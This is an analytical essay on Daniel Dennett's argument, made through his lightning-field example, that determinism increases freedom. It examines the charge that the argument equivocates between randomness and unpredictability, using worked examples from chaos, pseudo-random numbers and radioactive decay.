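# Daniel Dennett's argument that determinism increases freedom, and the objection that it equivocates on randomness and prediction

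## Determinism, free will and the main positions

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people can act freely if everything they do follows from what happened before they were born. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher, thought they can. He went further in *Pulling Our Own Strings* (2003), an interview with the science correspondent Ronald Bailey published in *Reason*, saying that "we have more freedom if determinism is true than if it isn't". He gave the example of a person who has to cross a field while lightning is striking. Critics reply that the argument depends on the word "random" changing meaning partway through.

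### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. One past and one set of laws allow exactly one future. "Fixes" is meant logically. On the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), a complete description of the world at one time plus a complete statement of the laws entails a complete description of the world at any other time, much as the premises of a valid argument entail its conclusion. (For the free will debate only the forward direction, from past to future, usually matters.)

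Suppose a toy world contains only twenty dominoes in a row and has two laws. A standing domino stays standing unless something strikes it, and a domino struck by its neighbour falls and strikes the next one a tenth of a second later. At noon the first domino strikes the second, and the other eighteen are standing. The laws and the state of the dominoes at noon allow only one future, in which the twentieth domino is struck 1.8 seconds after noon.

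If the law for the eighth domino is changed so that it falls with a probability of 0.9 when struck and otherwise stays up, the same state at noon allows two futures. Either all twenty dominoes fall, or seven fall and thirteen remain standing. Even an observer who knew the whole past and every law could only give the first outcome a probability of 0.9. A chance is a probability that remains strictly between 0 and 1 given the whole past and the laws. The altered world is indeterministic, although eighteen of the nineteen dominoes that can be struck behave exactly as before. Indeterminism is the denial of determinism, so it requires only one event that the past and the laws leave open, and most events need not be random.

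The definition needs the state of the whole world because anything left out could later change the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Mary, who notices a lovely star one night and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier the starlight was still outside the solar system, so nothing inside the solar system at that time fixed what she would do. The same entry describes Ted going to the fridge for a beer. When we explain this by the football on television and his being a bit thirsty, we seem to have listed his reasons, and nobody feels threatened. But if we say that the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature entail that Ted gets his beer, we immediately worry about his freedom, since he had no say in either.

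Determinism doesn't imply that anybody could predict the future or that our choices have no effects, though people often infer both. The thesis is about what the past and the laws of nature fix, whether or not anybody knows it. The view that a thing will happen no matter what anybody does is fatalism, and Dennett told Bailey that "Fatalism is determinism with you left out." In the deterministic domino world, the seventh domino was bound to fall, but it still knocks over the eighth, which would stay up if the seventh were removed. Choices can cause things in the same way. If a woman raises her hand because she chose to, then, other things being equal, her hand would have stayed down had she not made that choice. Philosophers on both sides of the free will debate mostly accept this.

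Nobody knows whether determinism is true. Many physicists think quantum mechanics has refuted it, but some versions of quantum mechanics are deterministic, such as Bohmian mechanics, in which particles follow definite paths. So the philosophical debate is largely about how determinism would affect free will if it were true, and one can take a firm view on that without having a view about the physics.

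### Free will and the positions on it

Free will is a kind of control over one's own acts. When a person acts of her own free will, the act is up to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common accounts of what this means, that she is the source of the act or that she was able to do something else. Picking up a cup of coffee illustrates the first, because the drinker does it, whereas her heartbeat merely goes on inside her. A voter who hesitates between two candidates illustrates the second, because her freedom seems to lie at least partly in being able to vote for either. Many philosophers require both conditions, while others think one is enough. Much of the interest in free will comes from moral responsibility, since it seems unfair to blame people for what was not up to them.

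If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, so it seems that a voter could cast only the vote she did. Conditions sufficient for that vote would also have been in place before she was born, so it is hard to see how she can be its ultimate source. The best-known argument built on these worries about free will, the consequence argument, starts from the fact that we control neither the remote past nor the laws of nature.

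Compatibilists hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world, though they need not believe that determinism is true. Early compatibilists, such as Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, contrasted freedom with constraint. They held that a person is free if he can do what he wants and nothing stops him, and that a locked door stops him in a way that a law of nature does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) shows that this account is too broad with the example of a person in the grip of hallucinations, who may do exactly what she wants, unobstructed, yet hardly acts of her own free will. Later compatibilists therefore require more for free will, though they disagree about what.

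Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist in a deterministic world. Those who are sure that we have free will conclude that determinism is false, a position called libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine of that name. Libertarians must explain where indeterminism enters human action, and they have done so in quite different ways. Roderick Chisholm thought that each of us, in acting, is "a prime mover unmoved", a cause that nothing else causes to act. Robert Kane appeals instead to ordinary events in an agent's deliberation that cause her decision without determining it.

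An incompatibilist can instead accept determinism and deny free will, a position called hard determinism. Baron d'Holbach, who held it in the eighteenth century, compared a human being to a swimmer who is carried along by a current and believes himself free because he sometimes consents to go where it takes him.

Hard determinism is one form of the sceptical view that we have no free will, but another form doesn't depend on determinism. Aristotle thought that a person's acts come from his character, and that he is answerable for his character because his earlier choices helped to form it. But those earlier choices came from a character too, and so on back to a childhood that nobody chooses. A sceptic can use this regress whether or not determinism is true, because indeterminism would not make anyone the author of his own character. Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, finds the case against true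 moral responsibility very strong, and adds that the experience of choosing leaves many people with a conviction of absolute responsibility that no argument changes. A sceptic of this kind agrees with the incompatibilist that there is no free will in a deterministic world, but only because he thinks there is none in any world.

### Dennett and the three claims

Dennett was a compatibilist throughout his career. He studied at Harvard and then at Oxford under Gilbert Ryle, who had mocked the idea of an immaterial mind as "the ghost in the machine", and he taught at Tufts University for five decades. His first book on the subject was *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984). As its subtitle suggests, he asked what people want free will for, and then tried to show that science leaves them the kinds that matter, above all the kind that moral responsibility requires. In the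 preface to a later edition he described this as a clean-up job, "saving everything that mattered about the everyday concept of free will". He did not think that a freedom worth wanting requires the ability to do otherwise in exactly the same circumstances.

*Freedom Evolves* (2003) adds an evolutionary history of freedom. The first living things could not sense anything beyond their membranes, but over billions of years some evolved eyes, ears and brains. "Brains are for anticipating the future," Dennett wrote, so that an animal can act in time. Language lets humans pool what they know and look much farther ahead than any other species. In an interview that year (Taylor 2003, *An outrageous optimist finds freedom in the cells*), he said this foresight is why we are so much freer than other organisms. Freedom in this sense is a natural ability that small children have not yet acquired, and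 he told Publishers Weekly (2003) that it "could go extinct".

Peter van Inwagen, a leading incompatibilist, complained in a review of *Elbow Room* that, for all the book's merits, we learn nothing from it about whether we can be morally accountable for acts that follow logically from the laws of nature and the remote past. The complaint has some force, because an incompatibilist can accept Dennett's whole account of eyes and brains and still ask whether a creature with those abilities could ever do anything other than what it does. Dennett's answer, in effect, was that this further ability isn't worth wanting, which is a claim about value as much as about metaphysics.

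If freedom is an ability to foresee and steer, it comes in degrees, and one can sensibly ask which kind of world has more of it. That makes it important to keep three claims apart:

- The compatibility claim: determinism does not rule out freedom.
- The enhancement claim: we have more freedom if determinism is true than if it is false.
- The claim that freedom requires determinism, so that there is none without it.

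Suppose we could score a person's freedom from 0 to 10. If she scores 6 in a deterministic world and 6 in an indeterministic one, the compatibility claim is true and the other two are false. The compatibility claim would still be true if she scored 6 and 8. If she scores 6 and 4, the compatibility and enhancement claims are both true. Freedom requires determinism only if she scores 0 in every indeterministic world. David Hume held that freedom requires determinism, and the view was common among compatibilists until the middle of the twentieth century. They thought that an act which didn't come from the agent's own motives couldn't be understood as her act.

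In the 2003 interview, Dennett claimed that freedom is compatible with determinism and then, with the words "In fact", that determinism increases freedom, as if the second claim merely strengthened the first. The second claim needs its own argument, because showing that a person can be free in a deterministic world does not show how free she would be in an indeterministic one. The comparison also depends on which indeterministic world is meant, since "determinism is false" covers both a world with a single undetermined event and a world with hardly any regularity. Most people would rather live in a deterministic world than in one with hardly any regularity, but it is much less obvious that a single undetermined event would reduce anyone's freedom.

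Later in the same interview, Dennett said that our growing power to avoid harm is "all independent of determinism". Sixteen years later, Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, described free will as an ability to control oneself and called this autonomy "independent of both determinism and indeterminism". This fits the compatibility claim very well. It is harder to reconcile with the enhancement claim, unless "independent" means only that autonomy can exist with or without determinism, perhaps in different amounts. It conflicts with the idea that freedom requires determinism, which is a good reason not to read that idea into the lightning example.

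### Equivocation

An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses, so that the conclusion only seems to follow. Suppose Anna, a strong swimmer, has stitches in her arm, and her doctor tells her she can't swim this week. People who can't swim need swimming lessons. Therefore, Anna needs swimming lessons. Both premises sound true, but the conclusion is absurd. By "can't swim", the doctor means that Anna should stay out of the water, while the second premise refers to people who don't know how to swim.

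Keeping to one sense throughout exposes the trick. If "can't swim" means lacking the skill, the doctor's remark is false. If it means having to stay out of the water, the remark is true but the premise about lessons is false. A critic has to show that no single sense makes both premises true. Showing that a word has two senses isn't enough, because most words do and that doesn't undermine most arguments. The charge against Dennett is that he uses "random" to mean "undetermined" when he contrasts a random world with a deterministic one, and "unpredictable" when he puts the person in the field at the mercy of the lightning.

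## Dennett's argument and the lightning field

### The passage in the interview

The argument takes up about a hundred words of the *Reason* interview, and Dennett gave it in reply to an objection. He had just said that human freedom is real and that it evolved. Bailey suggested that this might be only a more complicated form of determinism, since a bird may be more "determined" than we are, but we are still determined. "So what?" Dennett replied, saying that freedom and determinism are entirely compatible and that determinism increases freedom. Bailey asked him why.

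Dennett answered that if determinism is true, there is less randomness and less unpredictability. He said freedom requires the capacity to make "reliable judgments about what's going to happen next", because we base our actions on them. He asked Bailey to imagine having to cross a field where lightning is striking. If the lightning is deterministic, there is "some hope of knowing" when it will strike, so a runner can get information in advance and time her run. Dennett thought this much better than having to rely on "a completely random process", because if the lightning is random, "you're at the mercy of it".

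Dennett answers Bailey's objection about the person by discussing the lightning. The worry about determinism is that the past and the laws of nature fix when the runner sets off, not that they also fix when the lightning strikes. Dennett doesn't address that worry here, and instead points to a benefit that determinism would bring.

His next example, which he called "more telling", was genetic determinism, the idea that our genes settle what will become of us. Many people fear it, and Dennett thought they had completely misunderstood it. If the effects of our genes on our history of disease were "chaotic, let alone random", we could do nothing about them, as in Russian roulette. But if there are reliable patterns, or "a degree of determinism", we can take steps to protect ourselves. For example, babies with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component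 of most protein, so it builds up and damages the brain. Because this happens so regularly, doctors can test newborns and put those who have the disorder on a special diet, which prevents most of the damage.

The genetic example comes closer to Bailey's objection than the lightning example does, because the causes are inside the person. But a disease is still something that happens to her rather than a decision she makes.

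### The argument step by step

Dennett didn't set the argument out formally. It seems to go like this:

1. Freedom requires the capacity to judge reliably what will happen next and to act on that judgement.
2. The less unpredictability there is, the more reliable such judgements can be.
3. The less randomness there is, the less unpredictability there is.
4. There is less randomness if determinism is true than if it is false.
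5. So there is more freedom if determinism is true than if it is false.

Premise 1 is attractive because it is hard to control something without being able to anticipate what it will do. If turning a steering wheel left sometimes sent the car left and sometimes right, the driver could still turn the wheel, but she wouldn't be steering. The premise is also close to Dennett's definition of free will, which Bowen (2018) quotes in *Daniel Dennett on Free Will* as an "ability to see probable futures" in time to make something else happen instead. People who define free will differently could also accept premise 1, since it states only a requirement.

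Premise 2 is nearly a truism. A sailor can rely on a tide table because tides are regular enough to predict. Premise 3 is appealing because it fits familiar cases. Dice and roulette wheels are our standard examples of random things, and ordinary players can't forecast them. Loading a die so that it nearly always lands on six makes the results less random and much easier to predict.

Premise 4 looks true by definition. If a random event is one that the past and the laws of nature don't determine, a deterministic world contains no random events, and an indeterministic world must contain at least one. Premise 3 appeals to us because we think of dice rolls, which we can't predict, while premise 4 appeals to us because we think of events that nothing determines. Critics therefore suspect that "random" means different things in the two premises.

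Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them as stated. A car requires fuel, but it doesn't go faster on a full tank than on a half-full one. Freedom might likewise require some capacity for reliable judgement without increasing as the judgements become more reliable. Dennett clearly thought it does increase, since he held that seeing farther ahead makes us freer than other organisms. So it is fair to strengthen premise 1 to the claim that, other things being equal, freedom increases with the reliability of our judgements.

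Other things may not be equal, however. Determinism might make our judgements more reliable but also take away something else that freedom requires, as incompatibilists think it does. An incompatibilist can accept all four premises, agree that the runner is safer in a deterministic world, and still give the runner a score of 0 for freedom there. The lightning field therefore can't help to establish the compatibility claim. Dennett has to defend that claim in some other way before he can argue that determinism brings extra freedom.

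The word "can" in premise 2 also matters. The premises strictly imply only that we *could* have more freedom in a deterministic world, if we obtained the information. Similarly, a railway timetable makes it possible to be on the platform at the right moment, but a traveller who never sees it may still miss the train. Dennett is just as modest when he writes of "some hope of knowing", whereas the bolder enhancement claim is that we do have more freedom.

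### What is compared with what

The enhancement claim compares two whole worlds, since determinism is a thesis about everything that happens. In the example, though, Dennett calls the lightning deterministic or random, so he seems to be comparing two fields. He explains why one field is better by mentioning information, which suggests a third comparison, between a runner who knows when the lightning will strike and one who doesn't. A numerical example shows that these comparisons are different.

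Suppose the run takes twenty seconds and any flash during it will hit the runner. In a regular field, lightning strikes exactly once a minute, on the minute. In a random field, each second has a one-in-sixty chance of a strike, regardless of earlier strikes. Both fields get one flash a minute on average. A runner who knows the regular field's timetable can set off just after a flash and cross safely. In the random field, she has about a 29 per cent chance of being hit whenever she goes, and watching the sky for an hour won't help her pick a better moment. Dennett is therefore right that the regular field is safer for a runner who knows its timetable.

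Suppose someone arrives at the regular field knowing nothing about the timetable and sets off at once. She would meet a flash if she started in the last twenty seconds of a minute, so she should put her risk at one in three, slightly worse than in the random field. The lightning is as deterministic for her as it was for the runner who crossed safely, and the two runners differ only in what they know. She could instead wait, notice the pattern and then go. "Some hope of knowing" means that the regular field has a pattern for her to find, though she might not be able to find one in a real thunderstorm.

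A completely random process is an extreme case of an indeterministic one. Suppose the lightning in another field can strike only on the minute, and has a 0.9 chance of striking each minute. This lightning is indeterministic, but a runner who knows the pattern can cross as safely as in the regular field by setting off just after the minute. Dennett compares a deterministic field with a completely random one, which makes the difference look much larger than if he had supposed only that the lightning wasn't deterministic.

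Extending the example from a field to a whole world is harder still. Determinism is false if even one event is undetermined, and that event might be the decay of an atom in a distant galaxy. The lightning over the runner's field could then be as regular as ever, and she would be no worse at crossing it. Anyone who defends the enhancement claim with this example also has to claim that an indeterministic world would have chance in the things people need to foresee.

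In the genetic example, Dennett himself stops discussing whole worlds. Determinism, as a thesis about the world, is either true or false, so by "a degree of determinism" he must mean the reliability of the patterns he has just mentioned. A gene that leads to a disease in 80 of every 100 carriers is a better guide than one that does so in 20, but a doctor can use either, even if who falls ill is partly a matter of chance.

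His word "chaotic" is odder. In mathematics, a chaotic system is usually a deterministic one in which tiny differences at the start soon become large, so nobody can forecast it for long. If Dennett meant this, he put some deterministic processes on the bad side of his comparison. Russian roulette is a strange choice too. Where the bullet comes to rest presumably depends on how hard the player spins the cylinder, and he can't avoid the bullet because he can't tell where it is. The example supports the claim that we are freer where there are reliable patterns and we can discover them. This is plausible, but it isn't the enhancement claim, since an indeterministic world can have such patterns too.

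### Other versions in Dennett's work

The lightning field doesn't appear in the interviews about *Freedom Evolves* that Dennett gave to Publishers Weekly and Laurie Taylor around the same time, or in Bailey's review of the book. Dennett may have come up with the example for the occasion, though he could have used it elsewhere.

One line in the book sounds like the enhancement claim: "determinism is the friend, not the foe, of those who dislike inevitability" (quoted by the philosopher Jerry Fodor in *Why would Mother Nature bother*, London Review of Books). Calling determinism a friend suggests that it helps us, not merely that it does no harm. But Dennett's argument is more cautious. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, sets it out from the book's second chapter. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders that avoid harms, so in those worlds some things are avoided. Whatever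 is avoided is avoidable. So not everything in those worlds is inevitable, and determinism doesn't imply inevitability. None of these steps mentions indeterministic worlds, so the argument leaves open that they might contain just as many avoiders, or more. If the argument works, it removes one reason for rejecting the compatibility claim.

Dennett came closer to the reasoning of the lightning field when he told Laurie Taylor that "the very predictability that science gives you" makes more things avoidable. Here too, the benefit comes from what people have found out. Bailey's review repeats a related argument from the book, that life depends on regularities and couldn't have arisen if everything were random. That is a good reason to value regularities, but the alternative is again a world in which everything is random.

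Shortly before the interview, Dennett made a weaker claim in "Who's Afraid of Determinism?" (2002), written with Christopher Taylor. Information Philosopher's critical reply, *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, quotes them as saying that "introducing indeterminism adds nothing in the way of worthwhile possibilities, opportunities, or competences". If that is right, a person who scores 6 for freedom in a deterministic world can't gain anything from indeterminism, but the enhancement claim is true only if she would lose something.

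The same reply quotes a 1978 article in which Dennett asked whether "a random-but-deterministic generation process" would do as well in human deliberation as an undetermined one. He suggested that the thoughts that occur to a person might be unpredictable simply because they depended on something irrelevant, such as what she had for breakfast. So Dennett knew that a process could be random in one sense and still be deterministic, but in the lightning example he treats the two as opposites.

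In Cashin-Garbutt's *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience* (2019), Dennett repeated that free will doesn't depend on whether determinism is true. According to Brincker's *Evolution Beyond Determinism* (2015), he also allowed that some randomness might be useful, and that evolution or culture might select for it. A hare that zigzags at random may escape a fox that would have caught a more orderly hare, so less randomness may not always mean more control.

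In the Salon interview *The truth about free will* (2014), Dennett says that we should each be "a little bit unpredictable", because other people may try to manipulate us. For example, a customer who can't hide how much she wants an antique will pay too much for it. Fodor wanted a free agent to be far less predictable, like Eve with the apple, so free that "even God couldn't tell which way she'd jump". Dennett rejected that ideal in his 2019 lecture, where he said that we need to keep our thinking private but don't need absolute unpredictability.

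Dennett can hold all this and still want predictable lightning, because lightning isn't trying to control anybody. Premise 2 is then about the unpredictability of whatever the agent has to judge, not the agent's own unpredictability. But agents also have to judge one another. The customer's poker face protects her freedom by making her unpredictable to the dealer, which makes his judgements less reliable and so reduces his freedom.

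## Whether determined events are predictable ones

Dennett argues that determinism means less randomness (premise 4), that less randomness means less unpredictability (premise 3), and that less unpredictability makes judgements more reliable (premise 2). In the *Reason* interview he said "There's less unpredictability" straight after "there's less randomness", as though repeating the point. Whether the two claims are equivalent depends on what "random" means.

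### Three senses of "random"

In everyday speech, "random", "by chance" and "unpredictable" are near-synonyms, and Lüthy and Palmerino (2016) note how strongly such terms overlap. Scientists can use them just as loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* quotes an evolution textbook that uses "chance" and "randomness" interchangeably and explains both as our inability to predict which of several outcomes will occur. This is harmless for most purposes, but it matters for Dennett's argument because "random" covers three different ideas.

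In one sense, an event is random if it happens by chance, which depends on the process that produced it. A coin lying heads up on a table may have landed that way after a toss, or somebody may have put it down like that, and we can't tell which by looking at it. On the standard view of quantum mechanics, the decay of a radioactive atom happens by chance.

"Random" can also mean patternless, which is a property of a whole sequence of events. The philosopher Thomas Icard says that something is random to the extent that it has no short description. Mathematicians make this precise by measuring the length of the shortest computer program that prints the sequence. A very short program can print "01" five hundred times, but for most sequences of a thousand digits, no program is much shorter than one that lists the digits one by one, so those sequences are patternless.

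Finally, an event may be random to a particular person because she can't predict it. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, uses a thought experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher. A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and the experimenters give her eight cups, four of each kind. The order has to be random to her, or she might guess it, but not to the experimenters, who need to know it to mark her answers. Eagle thinks scientists generally use "random" in this sense. On his definition, an event is random for a predictor if her evidence makes no difference to how probable she should think it, given the best theory she can use.

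Events can be random in one of these senses but not in the others. A fair coin might by chance land heads more than 700 times in a thousand tosses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a program could use the long runs of heads to print the sequence from a shorter description. Writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) gives the sequence 011011100… In the long run every block of digits turns up as often as any other block of the same length, so the sequence passes some of the usual tests for randomness, yet anyone who knows the rule can continue it for ever. Eagle discusses the philosopher Timothy Williamson's example of playing chess regularly against a much stronger opponent. The weaker player can't foresee the opponent's moves, although the opponent follows a strategy and doesn't choose them by chance.

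Even chance and indeterminism aren't quite the same. The physicist and philosopher John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a dome with a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there or to start sliding at any moment, but they give no probability for when it will slide. If lightning were like that, the runner wouldn't even have odds to go by. Some philosophers also defend chances in a deterministic world. Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, reports that this view is becoming more common, although it seems natural to think that if one horse is determined to win a race, no other horse has a chance of a half of winning. If the view's defenders are right, a deterministic world may contain plenty of chance, and premise 4 isn't true by definition. The stricter usage followed here, on which determinism leaves no chances, is more favourable to Dennett.

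### Determined but unpredictable

Computers usually produce "random" numbers by calculation. A pseudo-random number generator starts from a number called the seed and applies a fixed rule repeatedly. Suppose the rule is to multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From the seed 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on, until after sixteen steps it returns to 7 and repeats. The seed and the rule fix every number on the list, but the list looks fairly haphazard to anyone who knows neither.

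A careful observer would soon notice that this generator alternates between odd and even numbers. Generators in practical use are far better. The Mersenne twister, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, produces 2^19937 − 1 numbers before it repeats, and that count is itself about six thousand digits long. Programs often take the seed from the computer's clock. Anyone who knows the seed and the rule can predict every number, but after seeing only a few numbers, an observer who knows neither can do little more than guess.

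In a passage that Information Philosopher quotes, Dennett and Christopher Taylor wrote that pseudo-random numbers come so close to genuinely random ones that "no ordinary mortals can tell the difference". The runner couldn't tell the difference either. If a hidden pseudo-random number generator timed the lightning, every strike would be determined, but she would be no better able to avoid the strikes than if they came by chance.

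We never know the exact present state of anything in nature, so nobody needs to hide the seed to make events unpredictable. In a chaotic system, even a tiny error about the present soon makes a forecast useless. A simple example is the doubling map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole-number part, and repeats the process on each result, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2.

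Suppose we measure the starting number and learn only that it lies between 0.137 and 0.138. Each step doubles the width of the range of possible values. After nine steps the number could be anything from 0.144 to 0.656. After ten steps the original uncertainty of one in a thousand has grown 1,024 times and fills the whole range from 0 to 1, so we can no longer use our measurement to narrow down where the number is. Yet the rule involves no chance, and anyone who started with the exact number could calculate the exact result.

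The same reasoning gives a general formula for how far ahead we can forecast. Let δ be the error in our measurement of the starting state, Δ the largest error we can tolerate in the forecast, and λ the rate at which small errors grow. After a time T the error has grown to δ × e^(λT). Setting this equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecasting horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

For the doubling map, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. With δ = 0.001 and Δ = 1, the horizon is ten steps, as we just found. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more accurately would add only another ten. Eagle argues that prediction in such cases gets exponentially harder, because each extra step requires us to multiply our accuracy again. If errors in some system doubled every minute, we would need to know its present state to about one part in a billion billion to forecast it an hour ahead. Eagle adds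 that measuring a system disturbs it slightly, because we have to interact with it.

A chaotic process can also be random in the sense of being patternless. Suppose we watch the doubling map and write down 0 whenever the number is below a half and 1 otherwise. The record gives the binary digits of the starting number, and for nearly all starting numbers those digits are as disorderly as the tosses of a fair coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with a two-dimensional relative of the doubling map called the baker's transformation, which stretches a square to twice its width, cuts it in half and stacks the halves. It also mentions a more realistic example, Edward Lorenz's model of air rising and sinking in the atmosphere. The model is deterministic, but small differences at the start grow until they make the forecast unreliable.

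### Chancy but predictable

Undetermined events can also be predictable. Iodine-131, which hospitals use to treat thyroid disease, has a half-life of about eight days. On the standard view of quantum mechanics, each atom has a 50% chance of decaying in that time, and nothing in the past determines whether it will. Of 100 atoms, we should expect about 50 to be left after eight days, give or take 5. In general, with N atoms we expect N/2 to be left, with a typical deviation of √N/2, so the deviation shrinks relative to the number left as N grows. A large hospital dose contains roughly 10^16 atoms. If it stays in its vial for eight days, half of them will be left, give or take about one part in a hundred million.

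Nobody can say which atoms those will be, but the hospital doesn't need to know. Most of the objects we deal with contain enormous numbers of atoms, so they can behave very regularly even if chance governs each atom. Information Philosopher calls this "adequate determinism", a slightly misleading name for statistical regularity in a world where determinism is false.

Dennett could fairly object that the runner is more like a single atom than a vial. An insurer who covers a million farmers can predict quite well how many will be struck by lightning in a year, but that doesn't help a farmer decide whether to cross his field now.

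But chance events can be predictable individually as well as in large numbers. An atom of uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so the chance that it decays in the next minute is about three in ten million billion. Whether it does is as undetermined as anything could be. Yet the prediction that it won't is safer than any we make about a bus or a friend, even if buses and friends are deterministic. A single event is easier to predict the closer its chance is to 0 or 1, and an undetermined event's chance can be arbitrarily close to either.

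So there are determined events that we can't predict and undetermined ones that we can. For a human or any other finite predictor, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal determinism.

### The lightning field in numbers

Suppose the runner takes one minute to cross the field, lightning strikes the field once every ten minutes on average, and any strike while she is crossing will hit her. She can wait safely at the edge for as long as she likes. There are four versions of the field.

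In the timetable field, the strikes are determined and she can find out exactly when they will come. Since they are ten minutes apart on average, some gaps must last at least ten minutes. She waits for one and crosses without risk.

In the chance field, strikes come by chance at a constant rate of 0.1 per minute, whatever has happened before. If we divide her minute into sixty seconds, each second has a 0.1/60 chance of a strike, so the chance of no strike in the minute is (1 − 0.1/60)^60, or about 0.905. As the divisions get finer, this approaches e^(−0.1), also about 0.905. Her risk is therefore 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent, whenever she goes.

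In the hidden field, a good pseudo-random generator times the strikes to imitate the chance field. The runner knows the average rate but not the seed. Whether a strike will come during her minute is already settled, so in one sense her risk is either 0 or 100 per cent. But she can't tell which, and her most reasonable estimate is 9.5 per cent. If a thousand people like her crossed at a thousand different times, about 95 would be hit, the same as in the chance field.

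In the phased field, the strikes also come by chance, but the sky has two phases, each lasting a long time and taking up half the total. The rate is 0.01 strikes per minute in the quiet phase and 0.19 in the active phase, so the average is still 0.1. The runner can see which phase it is, perhaps from the clouds. If she waits for a quiet phase, her risk is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1.0 per cent. If she goes in an active one, it is 1 − e^(−0.19), or 17.3 per cent.

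| Field | How the strikes come about | What the runner can find out | Risk of one crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Determined | The time of every strike | 0 |
| Phased, quiet | Chance, 0.01 per minute | That the phase is quiet | 1.0% |
| Hidden | Determined | Only the average rate | 9.5% (by her lights) |
| Chance | Chance, 0.1 per minute | Only the average rate | 9.5% |
| Phased, active | Chance, 0.19 per minute | That the phase is active | 17.3% |

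A sensible runner is nearly ten times safer in the phased field, where every strike happens by chance, than in the hidden field, where every strike is determined. She is safer because she can tell the two phases apart. If she couldn't, her risk in the phased field would be about 9.1 per cent, barely lower than in the hidden field.

Information can be partial. Suppose an instrument in the hidden field warns the runner of 80 per cent of strikes, and the ones it misses are scattered irregularly. If she crosses when there is no warning, only the missed strikes can hit her. They come at an average rate of 0.02 per minute, so her risk falls greatly, to about 2.0 per cent, but this is still twice her risk in a quiet phase of the phased field. The instrument would have to warn her of 90 per cent of strikes to make the two risks equal.

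Real lightning is most like the phased field. Forecasters can often say a day ahead that thunderstorms are likely in a region. Once a storm has formed, they can track it by radar and satellite and locate its flashes within seconds using networks of sensors, so they can warn people in its path some minutes before it arrives. But they can't predict the exact second or spot of the next ground strike. Accordingly, the standard safety advice in the United States is to wait for a quiet phase, by going indoors at the sound of thunder and staying there until half an hour after the last of it. Nobody knows whether the exact moment of a flash is determined or partly a matter of chance, and the advice would be the same either way.

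### The charge of equivocation

Some critics accuse Dennett of changing the meaning of his main terms. The essay *Daniel Dennett's Choice*, for example, says that he offers readers "diminished definitions" of determinism and free will, and that they have been "baited and switched". That complaint is hard to settle, since philosophers are entitled to propose definitions. The charge that he equivocates on "random" is narrower and easier to test, because we can put each sense of the word into premises 3 and 4 and see whether any of them makes both true.

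| If "random" means | Premise 3: less randomness brings less unpredictability | Premise 4: there is less randomness if determinism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined | False: a hidden generator can replace chance and leave the runner guessing | True by definition |
| Patternless | Doubtful: a pattern may be too well hidden to use | Doubtful: determined sequences can be patternless |
| Unpredictable to the runner | True by definition | Doubtful: it depends on what she can find out |

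No row makes both premises true as they stand. If Dennett meant "undetermined" in premise 4 and "unpredictable" in premise 3, both are true, but they don't share a term, so the argument equivocates. The charge is therefore sound against the argument as he worded it. But it would be unfair to make too much of this, since he was answering a journalist's one-word question. According to *Informavores have choices*, a Times Higher Education review of *Freedom Evolves*, he observed in the book that a spun coin's randomness doesn't come from a lack of deterministic causes.

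One might try to rescue premise 3 by taking "unpredictability" to mean unpredictability in principle. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object, and could do any calculation. He wrote that it would see the future as clearly as the past. This intelligence can predict every flash if determinism is true, but not if some flashes come by chance. So fewer undetermined events mean less unpredictability for it, and premise 3 is true when "random" means "undetermined".

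The problem is then with premise 2. Even if Laplace's intelligence can predict the lightning, the runner's judgements are no more reliable unless it tells her what it knows. "Unpredictable" now means unpredictable to Laplace's intelligence in premise 3 and unpredictable to the runner in premise 2. As the cups of tea show, whether an event is predictable depends on who is predicting it, and Dennett's argument works only if the predictor is the same throughout.

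Eagle suspects that people make this move so easily because of Laplace, who explained determinism by describing a perfect predictor. For a long time people treated determinism and predictability as one idea. When philosophers separated them, Eagle says, they kept linking randomness to indeterminism when they should have linked it to unpredictability. This is plausible, and it would explain why Dennett's two sentences about randomness and unpredictability sound so natural together.

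### "Some hope of knowing"

Dennett has a good reply, which the words "some hope" suggest. He can use "random" to mean "happening by chance" throughout, and claim only that chance limits prediction and that determinism removes this limit.

To calculate the limit, suppose a forecaster has to say whether lightning will strike in the next minute, and the chance that it will is p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* explains David Lewis's principle that a reasonable person who knows the chance of something, and nothing else relevant, should be exactly that confident that it will happen. The forecaster can then do no better than name the likelier outcome. She is wrong with probability p if she says "no strike" and 1 − p if she says "strike", so her chance of error is at least the smaller of the two, min(p, 1 − p). In the chance field that minimum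 is 9.5 per cent. Better instruments, a meteorologist's help or years of studying the sky wouldn't reduce it, because the information she lacks doesn't exist. If determinism is true, p is always 0 or 1, so the minimum is always 0 and there is no limit of this kind on how accurate she could become.

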